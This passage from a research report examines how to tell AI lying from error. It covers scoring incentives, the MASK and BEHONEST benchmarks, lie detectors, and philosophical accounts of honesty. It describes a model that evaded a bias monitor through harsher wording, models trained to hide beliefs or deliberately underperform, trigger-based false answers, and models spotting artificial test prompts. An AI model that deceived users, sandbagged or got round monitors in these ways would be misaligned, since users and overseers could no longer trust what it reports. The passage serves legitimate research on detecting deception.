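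A model may have information about its own ignorance without expressing it in words. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese and gave it real and invented historical events. The model's perplexity, which is higher for text it predicts less well, averaged 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented ones. But the model used phrases of uncertainty less often on unfamiliar questions (3.5 per cent) than on familiar ones (8.3 per cent). It appears to have copied a convention from its training text, in which ministers politely profess ignorance before giving detailed answers.

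Perplexity can rise because a combination of names and deeds is unusual, so a rise doesn't show that the model judged the events false. The result does suggest that pre-training alone teaches a model when people say "I don't know", not when the model itself should say it. That makes the incentives in later training important.

### Why tests reward a confident guess

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

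Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from a guess, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs 3 points, and the guess with a 30 per cent chance now loses 1.8 points on average.

The argument explains confident guessing better than changing guesses. In the earlier birthday example, the model gave July, its most likely month, a probability of 0.40. If the model's probabilities are the true chances, always answering "July" scores 0.40 on average, while sampling a month each time scores about 0.35. A test that counts only right answers therefore rewards guessing but slightly penalises varying the guess.

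A model can still use disagreement between runs to decide when not to answer. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models each answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The error rates are calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| Model | Right: normal | Right: with check | Wrong: normal | Wrong: with check |
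|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models with the check scored higher at every penalty, including zero. At zero, abstaining makes no sense, so the models chose the better of their two answers instead. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model judged that its two wrong answers agreed.

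Even when told the penalty for an error, the models did not judge their own reliability well. Without the check, all four scored below zero when an error lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious an error would be, which makes tests with stated penalties less realistic.

Training on human ratings may also encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so this training can reward confidence directly, and changing the tests would not remove that incentive. The incentive from tests can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini (16.0 per cent against 20.6). GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 20.8 per cent of the questions,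 while o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 per cent.

### What developers ask for

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did this work at OpenAI, call the ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse an error is. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the ranking allows no answer to be worth either 0.2 or 0.5. A model that is 30 per cent sure should guess in the first case and abstain in the second.

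Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, uses a "net score". It adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues caution that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that was always wrong and always claimed 0 per cent confidence would have no calibration error.

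Neither OpenAI's ranking nor the net score requires a model to tell the user that it might have answered differently. Suppose a model's ten answers to the same question split 6, 3 and 1, and the most common one has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Giving that answer earns 0.2 points on average under the net score, whether or not the model mentions its doubts.

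## Experiments that try to separate lying from error

In most experiments on lying, researchers take a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and count a lie if the model contradicts that answer when it has a reason to say something false. A model that is simply mistaken should make the same mistake both times.

### How MASK counts a lie

The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues applies this design to more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. Some prompts create a situation in which a well-known fact is inconvenient, and some confront the model with a falsehood it has already told. Others ask the model to invent statistics, produce disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. The remaining prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story.

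For a well-known fact, Ren and colleagues compare the response under pressure with the answers to three neutral questions, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. If those answers disagree, they record "no belief" instead of a lie. This rule removes many innocent contradictions, but the test can still count some as lies. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80 per cent of the time in every setting, so the pressure has no effect. All five neutral answers will be "yes" about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and in a fifth of those cases the model will answer "no" under pressure. The test would then record a lie on about 7 per cent of attempts by chance.

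When the prompt supplies the facts, the researchers assume that the model accepts them and do not check what it believes.

The test can also miss deception. It does not count evasive responses as lies, so it lets through lies of omission, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Each example also tests only one statement. Smith and colleagues describe a case in which a visitor asked a church's assistant whether the staff knew of any rodents. The model admitted that they did, so it passed, but it invented the reassuring detail that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary.

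In the original MASK results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many models that scored well on tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, gave 334 MASK examples to three newer open models. When the prompts had no added instruction to say something false, the researchers judged 27 per cent of responses from Qwen3-32B to be deceptive, 22 per cent from GLM-4.7-Flash and 8 per cent from GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers used their own labelling rules, so these figures are not MASK scores.

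### A reflex, a role or a changed belief

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because each apparent case has other plausible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the behaviour is a trained reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice will contradict what it tells other users, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

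The distinction is harder to draw in a more realistic example. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation in small ways to see whether the behaviour depends on the model's apparent beliefs or on a simple cue.

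The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were safe, and between lines of dialogue it described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze. This counts as dishonest under the MASK rules, but it reads like fiction, and a novelist who writes a lying character is not trying to deceive the reader.

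To test whether models treat such prompts as real, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter each MASK system prompt in real use, and asked the same about system prompts that developers had written for real applications. All the models except the smaller Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, without mentioning realism, what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. It very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

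This test shows that a model can recognise the prompts as artificial when asked, but not that it was treating them as artificial when it gave the false answer. Asking whether a prompt is plausible may itself lead the model to judge it artificial. The fictional style of the Gemini response is some evidence that the model treated the scenario as unreal without being asked.

The remaining explanation is that the prompt changed what the model believed, as may have happened when Gemini claimed to be Qwen. This is difficult to rule out. Researchers can usually establish what a model believes by questioning it in several ways, but a model keeping up a lie may answer those questions falsely too. Researchers then have to rely on what the model said in other contexts, where its beliefs may have been different.

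These objections apply most strongly to labelling individual answers. Ren and colleagues mainly used MASK to compare models, and Smith and colleagues accept that labelling errors matter less for that purpose. But the errors may not affect all models equally. If more capable models are quicker to recognise a scenario as fiction, they may say more false things in it without being any more willing to deceive a real user.

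### Proposed ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and conclude that none is sufficient. One is to ignore intent and look only for statements the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and every lie includes one. But this approach still requires knowing what the model believes, and it does not settle whether a line in a story counts as false.

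The model's written thinking can provide better evidence. If the model writes out a plan to mislead the user, there is usually little doubt that its response should be labelled deceptive. Smith and colleagues regard this method as sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning. However, the method labels a deceptive response as honest if the model doesn't write down its intent, so it can't be used to check whether a detector catches such responses.

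Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents that treat a claim as true. They still have to check whether the model believes the claim, and implausible claims are harder to train in. Agents offer another kind of evidence, because their actions can contradict their words, but a suspicious action in a real task also has more possible innocent explanations.

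Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception. They suggest using games in which lying helps a player win, which avoids the need for individual labels. If one of two equally matched players starts winning more than half the time when given a lie detector, the detector is probably providing useful information. The detector would have to work across different games, because in Werewolf it could succeed just by learning to recognise the werewolf.

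### Lie detectors and models with checked beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for firmer evidence of belief in models that researchers had trained to hide something. They examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some may have learned only to produce a certain output in response to a certain input. If a lie detector fails to flag such a model, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

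They therefore trained 13 new models, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion weights. One kind believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", and in its thinking it gave the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it noted in its thinking that it knew and should deny it, then claimed in its answer that it had no information.

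Cooney and colleagues removed answers whose thinking showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Because the models had been trained on examples of thinking, the signs in the remaining answers could have been a learned script, so the researchers also tested whether the belief affected new tasks. Among models with a belief about the user's gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60 per cent of these tasks and the newer one in 78 per cent. An earlier model trained to believe that the user was female had assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new mathematics questions.

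The researchers then tested three detectors that do not read the thinking. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Models told to lie by a prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive completions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
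| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the thinking did much better, scoring 0.82 on the trained models. This is partly because the researchers had selected only answers whose thinking revealed the belief. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a test model is lying already requires some way of detecting the lie.

Cooney and colleagues make three recommendations for checking beliefs through behaviour:

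- Avoid cases where the false answer may be a reflex that the model would not recognise as deceptive.
- Where there is doubt, verify that the belief persists across several contexts.
- Avoid changing the belief while checking it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but supplying part of the answer may plant the belief.

The French translation is a useful check because it depends on the user's gender without asking about it. Repeating a neutral question three times can show that an answer is stable, but it provides less evidence that the model uses the same information elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, and they do not claim that any single method is enough.

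### Whether deceptive answers are less stable

MASK counts a response as a lie only if the model's answers to neutral prompts are stable. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that instability under pressure may also be informative. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The model chooses between correcting the manager, which the researchers labelled honest, and accepting the praise, which they labelled deceptive. When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option in about 80 per cent of cases.

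The researchers then disturbed the choices in three ways. They reworded the dilemma and sometimes swapped the order of the options. They sampled four more passages of reasoning at a temperature of 1. They also added small random changes to the model's internal activations as it wrote. In every test, deceptive choices flipped to honest ones much more often than honest choices flipped to deceptive ones.

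Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of the model's space of internal states, so a small change is more likely to move the model out of one. To test this, they took the internal states from two passages of reasoning that had ended in the same choice and moved gradually from one state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the honest choice stayed more likely than not along the whole path for all 192 pairs, but the deceptive choice did so for only 161. In Qwen 3 4B, both choices stayed more likely than not for every pair, and they differed only when the researchers added noise.

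The flip rates also have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model makes 80 honest and 20 deceptive choices, and 10 of each flip on a second run. The totals stay the same, but half the deceptive choices have flipped, compared with one in eight of the honest ones. When both runs sample from the same distribution, flips in the two directions must balance on average, because either run could have come first. The less common choice therefore has the higher flip rate, regardless of the subject. If most of a model's answers about a birthday were right, its wrong answers would flip at a higher rate for the same reason.

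This objection weakens the flip rates as evidence that deception has a special kind of instability, though they still have some use as a clue. It applies less to the experiment with paths between internal states, which compared equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs. The models were also choosing what to recommend in a moral dilemma, and their false statements about facts might flip at different rates.

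### How much a flipped answer proves

The following rates are assumed for illustration. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are lies, 40 per cent of lies flip when a researcher rewords the question, and 10 per cent of sincere answers flip. The probability that a flipped answer is a lie is then

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.095) ≈ 0.17.

Out of 1,000 answers, 20 lies and 95 sincere answers would flip. A flip therefore raises the probability of a lie from 5 to about 17 per cent, which is a reason to look more closely. But a researcher who called every flipped answer a lie would mislabel about 83 per cent of them. An answer that doesn't flip could also be a lie, since 30 of the 50 lies would not flip.

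The result depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4.1 received different grades for different wordings on about 30 per cent of short factual questions. If 30 per cent of sincere answers flipped, a flipped answer would be a lie only about 7 per cent of the time. If the model also lied consistently, so that only 5 per cent of its lies flipped, the chance that a flipped answer was a lie would be under 3 per cent, lower than it was before seeing the flip.

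Repeating the test may not help. If each flip were independent of the last, two flips in a row would raise the probability of a lie to about 46 per cent. But innocent flips tend to come from questions the model is unsure about. If the same 95 sincere answers flipped every time, while each lie had only a 40 per cent chance of flipping on each test, 8 of the 103 answers that flipped twice would be lies, or about 8 per cent.

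For this reason, a change of answer needs support from other evidence. Asad and colleagues require such evidence when they label answers as deceptive. They have a language model read the question, the tested model's thinking and final answer, and the correct answer, and flag attempts to mislead someone. If the thinking supports one answer and the tested model gives another, the contradiction counts as deception only if it is consequential and there is evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. If the evidence is insufficient, the label is "not deceptive". Ordinary errors and deceptive plans that the tested model considers but rejects don't count. These rules help keep innocent answers from being labeled deceptive, but they will miss deception that leaves no sign in the thinking.

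The researchers also had the models rate how likely each answer was to be true. When the models had not been told to say anything false, low ratings were a useful sign of deception. In randomly chosen pairs of one flagged and one unflagged answer, Qwen rated the flagged one lower 86 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark, and GLM 72 to 83 per cent. The models also rated their own flagged answers lower on average when they assessed them in a new conversation without the original instructions. A sincere guess could also receive a low rating, so the rating alone does not separate lying from guessing.

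The ratings did not help with some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a woman's name, versions of Gemma and Qwen rated their false answers as 84 and 87 per cent likely to be true on average. Asad and colleagues conclude that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. The models' answers with and without the name would clearly contradict each other, and the common design would count that as a lie.

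## Does inconsistency count against honesty? The arguments

A model trained to answer falsely whenever a woman's name appears may contradict itself without any sign that it detects the contradiction. Better experiments could reveal more about such a model's beliefs, but they would not settle whether to call it dishonest, because people disagree about what honesty requires. Some think sincerity is enough, while others also expect consistency, a concern for truth, or careful checking. Arguably, two contradictory answers can both be sincere.

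### Only competence suffers

On the narrowest account, a statement is dishonest only if it conflicts with what the speaker believes. This follows from the distinction between honesty and truthfulness, which *Truthful AI* also draws. If a model has never learned someone's birthday and wrongly guesses 15 June, the guess is not dishonest on this account, because the model has no belief about the date that the guess could contradict.

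This account's main advantage is that it separates faults that need different remedies. A search tool can help a model that fails to recall a fact, but it won't stop a model from withholding a fact it can recall. A developer who called both faults "dishonesty" could easily apply the wrong remedy.

Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, calls a system honest if it asserts only what it believes. If such a system says that the Earth is round, he argues, we can infer that it believes this and will not say the opposite later in the conversation. On this view, consistency is a result of honesty, but the inference also assumes that the belief stays the same:

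honest + stable belief → consistent.

Reversing the inference gives

inconsistent → dishonest, or no stable belief.

A contradiction therefore leaves two possibilities open, and most of the innocent causes are ways in which the second can be true.

Slips in random sampling are a problem for Evans's definition, because the software can pick a date that the model doesn't believe is correct. The definition doesn't mention intention, so under it such a slip makes the model dishonest.

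People also say "left" when they mean "right", and we call that a mistake because they did not mean to say it. But if dishonesty requires intention, and nobody can establish what a model intends, we could never call a model dishonest. *Truthful AI* avoids this problem by defining an AI "lie" in terms of selection instead of intention. On that definition, an unlucky draw is not a lie, because nothing selects for it, but it is still a failure of competence.

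### Consistency as part of honesty

The case for making consistency part of honesty is that a listener needs more from a speaker than momentary sincerity. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes asserting a claim as vouching for one's own belief in it. This explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. If a speaker would have vouched for the opposite a minute later, or in reply to the same question with an extra comma, a listener has little reason to rely on what the speaker says.

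Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a benchmark, *BEHONEST*, which tests whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge, avoids deceit and is consistent. They write that an honest model should "adhere to itself and remain steadfast" when irrelevant conditions change. They tested nine models from 2024 or earlier in four consistency scenarios.

| Scenario | What the test does | Measure | Best and worst results |
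|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Varies separators, spacing and capital letters | Gap between highest and lowest accuracy | GPT-4o, 2.1 points; Llama-2 13B, 6.5 points |
| Demonstration format | Makes A the right option in every worked example | Share of normal accuracy lost | GPT-4o, 7.7%; Llama-2 7B, 82.1% |
| Open-form consistency | Asks whether the model's own answer is reasonable | Share of its answers the model endorses | Llama-3 70B, 94.4%; Qwen1.5 14B, 44.4% |
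| Multiple-choice consistency | Asks "Are you sure?" and suggests a random wrong answer | Share of answers the model keeps | GPT-4o, 94.2%; Llama-3 70B, 33.6% |

The loss is relative, so a model whose accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent would have a loss of 50 per cent. The results for the demonstration format come from answers given without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning before answering reduced the loss for every model, and Llama-2 7B's loss fell to 49.6 per cent.

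These scenarios do not seem to measure a single trait. Llama-3 70B was the most likely to endorse its own answers but the least likely to keep them when a user disagreed. The disagreement scenario also penalises some good behaviour. Chern and colleagues found cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer after the user expressed doubt, and these corrections count as inconsistency if the test is whether the model keeps its first answer. The prompt-format scenario can miss inconsistency because it compares average accuracy, which can stay the same when individual answers change.

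Chern and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell dishonesty from inability. A model might deliberately change its response to suit a bias in the prompt, or it might be inconsistent because writing one token at a time limits it. Their scores combine the two, so a low score is a reason to investigate a model's honesty but doesn't establish that the model is dishonest.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, give consistency a more modest role, as indirect evidence that a model expresses its knowledge faithfully. They define honesty as recognising what one does and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and faithfully expressing what one knows (self-expression). One way to test self-expression is to establish what a model knows and then check whether it says so. Another is to ask about the same knowledge in several ways and measure whether the answers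 agree, without first establishing what the model knows.

Skipping the first step makes the test easier to run but its results harder to interpret. If a model has learned a fact and still gives three different answers, it has failed to express what it learned. If it never learned the fact, the same three answers show a failure of self-knowledge, because the model should have declined to answer.

The main objection to counting consistency as part of honesty is that a consistent liar would pass the test and a sincere but muddled speaker would fail it. In tests by Chern and colleagues, GPT-4o had the highest overall consistency score, 96.3 out of 100, but hid its identity in 96.9 per cent of responses when playing a werewolf in the game Werewolf. The two least consistent models, Llama-2 7B and 13B, hid theirs in only 29.0 and 6.8 per cent. The 13B model often gave itself away with phrases such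 as "as one of werewolves". Lying in a game that calls for it is poor evidence of a dishonest character, and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks, but the results do show that a model can be very consistent and also lie very readily.

Defenders can reply that consistency is only one requirement among several. The benchmark also tests for deceit, so a consistent liar should fail that part. But a speaker who is sincere and muddled would still be marked down for inconsistency. If a witness tells the police on Monday that the car was blue and on Tuesday that it was green, and means it both times, we would call the witness unreliable, but most of us would not say dishonest. Chern and colleagues define honesty as an ability to express knowledge accurately, without deception or inconsistency, so they can call the witness dishonest in their technical sense. But a reader who sees a low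 "honesty" score will probably suspect a motive that the test has not shown.

### Speaking without a settled belief

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasts liars with bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose, whether or not it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves misleading the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it is designed to produce text that looks like human writing.

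The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 fit this description well. The model gave a date each time, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. The best explanation is that it had no date to report or conceal. A supporter of this account would say that the model's fault was answering at all, and that asking whether it was honest misses this.

Common definitions of honesty give odd results for a speaker without beliefs. If honesty means never saying what one believes to be false, such a speaker is perfectly honest, because it believes nothing to be false. If honesty means asserting only what one believes, every assertion the speaker makes is dishonest. This report's working definition includes both requirements, so it doesn't clearly classify such a speaker as honest or dishonest.

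Philosophers also dispute whether a language model can assert anything. Zheng and colleagues tested a related question, whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave 12 models sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that". The models generally judged these less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. In a second version, a pupil read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it. Acceptance of the sentences rose by an average of 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it, compared with 15 and 6 points for an ordinary sentence. Most models therefore distinguished asserting a claim from reciting it.

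The researchers then described various combinations of evidence and belief and asked what the model could say in each. The models chose statements that matched the speaker's belief, even when her evidence pointed the other way, but they did not apply the same rule when interpreting another speaker's statements. Their written reasoning often cited the philosopher G. E. Moore, who described the paradox, and applied a known rule about such sentences. They may have learned that assertion requires belief as a fact about language, and knowing this fact is not evidence that their own assertions express beliefs.

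One objection is that "indifferent to truth" is too sweeping. Developers reward correct answers in training, and some models mostly decline the questions they would get wrong. In some tasks, a single degree of belief also predicts how the most capable models respond to many linked questions. A defender can reply by applying the account to individual claims, since someone who knows a lot about chemistry may still bluff about wine. The account then covers only confident answers to questions on which the model has no settled view.

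It is harder to explain how a system without beliefs could be indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense. A person who bluffs could have checked the facts and didn't bother, whereas dice have no attitude to the truth. Hicks and colleagues say that even if ChatGPT is not an agent, it can still be a machine that produces bullshit. But a machine can't be blamed for its attitude, so on this view the criticism applies to the people who build the system or pass on its answers without checking them.

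### Beliefs held in fragments

People can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railroad were at least 50 degrees apart, so all three could not be true.

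Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railroad, and both contained the belief that the street and railroad were parallel. No fragment contained all three claims, so Lewis says he never believed the contradiction as a whole. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

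Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street if he is on Nassau Street, but along the track if he is on the train. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of a person who uses different maps from an atlas at different times. A single inconsistent map would describe Lewis less well, because he never behaves as if Princeton had an impossible layout. In each place he acts on an ordinary view of the town, but the two views conflict.

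Lewis can sincerely say on the street that north is one way and on the train that it is another, because each answer expresses the belief that guides him at the time. In his earlier paper *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan holds that people's beliefs are generally divided like this, so if fragmented belief were enough to make someone dishonest, hardly anyone would be honest.

Two more of Egan's cases resemble findings about language models. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Models similarly recognise facts that they fail to produce. In the other case, which comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays chess expertly but explains strategy badly, and he gives his classmates terrible advice while winning his own game. Egan describes the advice as sincere, though someone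 who compared it with Ron's moves might suspect sabotage. A researcher who treats an AI agent's actions as proof of what it believes could misjudge the agent in the same way.

Fragments could be used to excuse any inconsistency. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that they merely redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. If a fragment is "active" whenever a person acts on the beliefs in it, then to say that people act on a belief when its fragment is active is only to say that they act on it when they act on it.

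A weaker claim is that someone who believes something will, in some circumstances, act as if it is true. Norby objects that this also describes people who don't believe it. Suppose a friend says that "the man with the gold tooth" stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the phrase to keep things moving, and during the conversation you behave as if the tooth were gold. A liar also behaves as if the lie were true while telling it, so a theory with a loose enough standard for belief could imply that every liar has a fragment that sincerely believes the lie.

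Egan accepts that the theory needs limits on how finely it divides up circumstances, and that some possible behaviour should count against any explanation in terms of beliefs. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) suggests that readers who object to the word "belief" can replace it with "information", because the question of how a mind organises its stored information remains. This is a good defence of research into storage, but not of the claim that both answers are honest, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes.

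Language models make it easier to limit what fragmentation can explain, because researchers can rerun a model and change one feature of its context at a time. They can reasonably require that the feature separating two fragments also predict answers to new questions. The direction of a question often meets this requirement, since a model trained on facts in one order tends to fail when new questions reverse that order. Random sampling doesn't meet it, because if the context is identical in two runs, nothing in it could have called up a different fragment. Fragmentation therefore can't make two randomly drawn birthdays sincere reports of two beliefs.

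The same approach can help distinguish a fragment from a lie. Suppose a sales assistant built on a language model tells engineers that a ladder is unsafe and tells customers that it is safe. Two fragments might explain this, one for technical discussions and one for sales. A tester could change the incentive, for example by telling the model that it will earn more if the customer chooses a different ladder. If the model now tells the customer that the first ladder is unsafe, its answer depends on what it stands to gain, as we would expect of a lie. If the answer stays the same, the fragment explanation is still possible, but the model could also be following a fixed habit.

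Some errors have nothing to do with fragments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a poor chess player who considers both the rules and the position of the pieces and still chooses the worse move. The player used all the relevant information but reasoned badly. The same may be true of a model that miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK when the word is in its prompt. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that fragmentation also fails to explain why people don't know everything that follows logically from what they know, which is Stalnaker's larger project. But they grant for the sake of argument that ordinary minds are often fragmented, so their objection doesn't affect Lewis's case.

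### Honesty as care

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams treats truthfulness as a pair of virtues. Sincerity is saying what you believe, and accuracy is taking the trouble to get your beliefs right. A neighbour who tells you the wrong time for the last bus, because she hasn't looked at a timetable for years, is sincere if she believes what she says. She hasn't lied, but she has fallen short on accuracy, and you could fairly say that she should have checked or told you she wasn't sure.

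On this account, confidently stating an unstable answer can be a fault even if the statement contradicts no belief. *Truthful AI* similarly proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements they should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

Negligence requires that someone could have known better, and a model often has little way of knowing that its answers are inconsistent. When it writes one answer, it can't see the others it might have written, and models have so far been poor at predicting their own behaviour. The developer, however, can ask the model a thousand questions ten times each before release and measure how often its answers change. If the inconsistency appears only across runs, the developer is the one who can discover it, and a failure to disclose it is mainly the developer's fault.

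The model's own conduct matters more when the signs of doubt appear in the same run. Suppose the model considers 1992 and 1994 in its thinking and finds no reason to prefer either, but then answers flatly, "It was founded in 1992." The answer expresses more confidence than the thinking supports. Even someone who cares only about sincerity could object, because stating a date flatly also tells the user that the speaker is sure of it. This example assumes that the thinking accurately records how the model reached its answer, which is not always true. The developer may share the blame if training rewarded the model for sounding certain.

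A duty of care requires only reasonable effort and a warning about known weaknesses. This answers the worry some critics may have that it turns every mistake into a moral failing. A careful doctor can misread a scan without being dishonest, and a speaker who is often wrong can still meet the duty, as long as the speaker admits to being often wrong.

How much warning is reasonable depends on how much it helps users and what it takes to provide. Suppose a model's answers are unstable on 300 of 1,000 questions, and two runs disagree half the time on those questions. A notice under every answer that the model makes mistakes doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Running every question twice and flagging disagreements would mark about 150 of the 300 unstable questions, but would take roughly twice as much computation. This kind of disclosure is possible but incomplete, and a developer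 could reasonably do more of it for medical questions than for film trivia.

Someone who agrees with everything above can still disagree about the word "honest". Williams separates accuracy from sincerity, so they can say that the neighbour was honest but careless. I would not call her dishonest either, but calling her only "honest" would leave out something that the person who missed the bus has a right to complain about.

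### The causes one by one

The accounts can agree on the facts about a contradiction and still judge it differently. The facts that matter most are whether the model probably held a belief that its answer contradicted, and whether anyone could have foreseen the instability and warned users about it.

| Cause | Is a contrary belief likely? | Could anyone foresee and disclose the instability? |
|---|---|---|
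| Sampling | Only if the model strongly favours another answer | Yes, by repeating the question |
| Rounding | Unlikely, because a flip needs a near-tie between two words | The overall rate, yes; a particular flip, rarely |
| Wording | Possible, if most other wordings produce the opposite answer | Yes, by testing paraphrases |
| Failed recall | The model has stored the fact but may not be using it | Partly, since obscure facts are at greater risk |
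| Reversal | Unlikely if the reverse link is missing | Yes, for facts that people usually state in one order |
| Dates | Possible, if the model has also stored the newer fact | Yes, because the developer knows when the training data end |
| Conversation drift | Possible, and hard to rule out | Yes, by asking before and after a conversation |
| Fragmented representation | Perhaps in another context, but not clearly in this one | Only with tests across contexts or of the model's internal states |

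The next table shows which of the same causes count as a breach of honesty ("Breach") under each account. The last column shows who is mainly at fault if nobody warns the user.

| Cause | Only competence suffers | Consistency is part of honesty | Indifference to truth | Fragmented belief | Honesty includes care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No breach; at most a slip | Breach | Applies if the model is guessing | Does not apply | Developer |
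| Rounding | No breach | Breach | Applies if the model is guessing | Does not apply | Developer |
| Wording | No breach | Breach | Applies if neither answer is settled | Applies only if the wording also predicts other answers | Developer |
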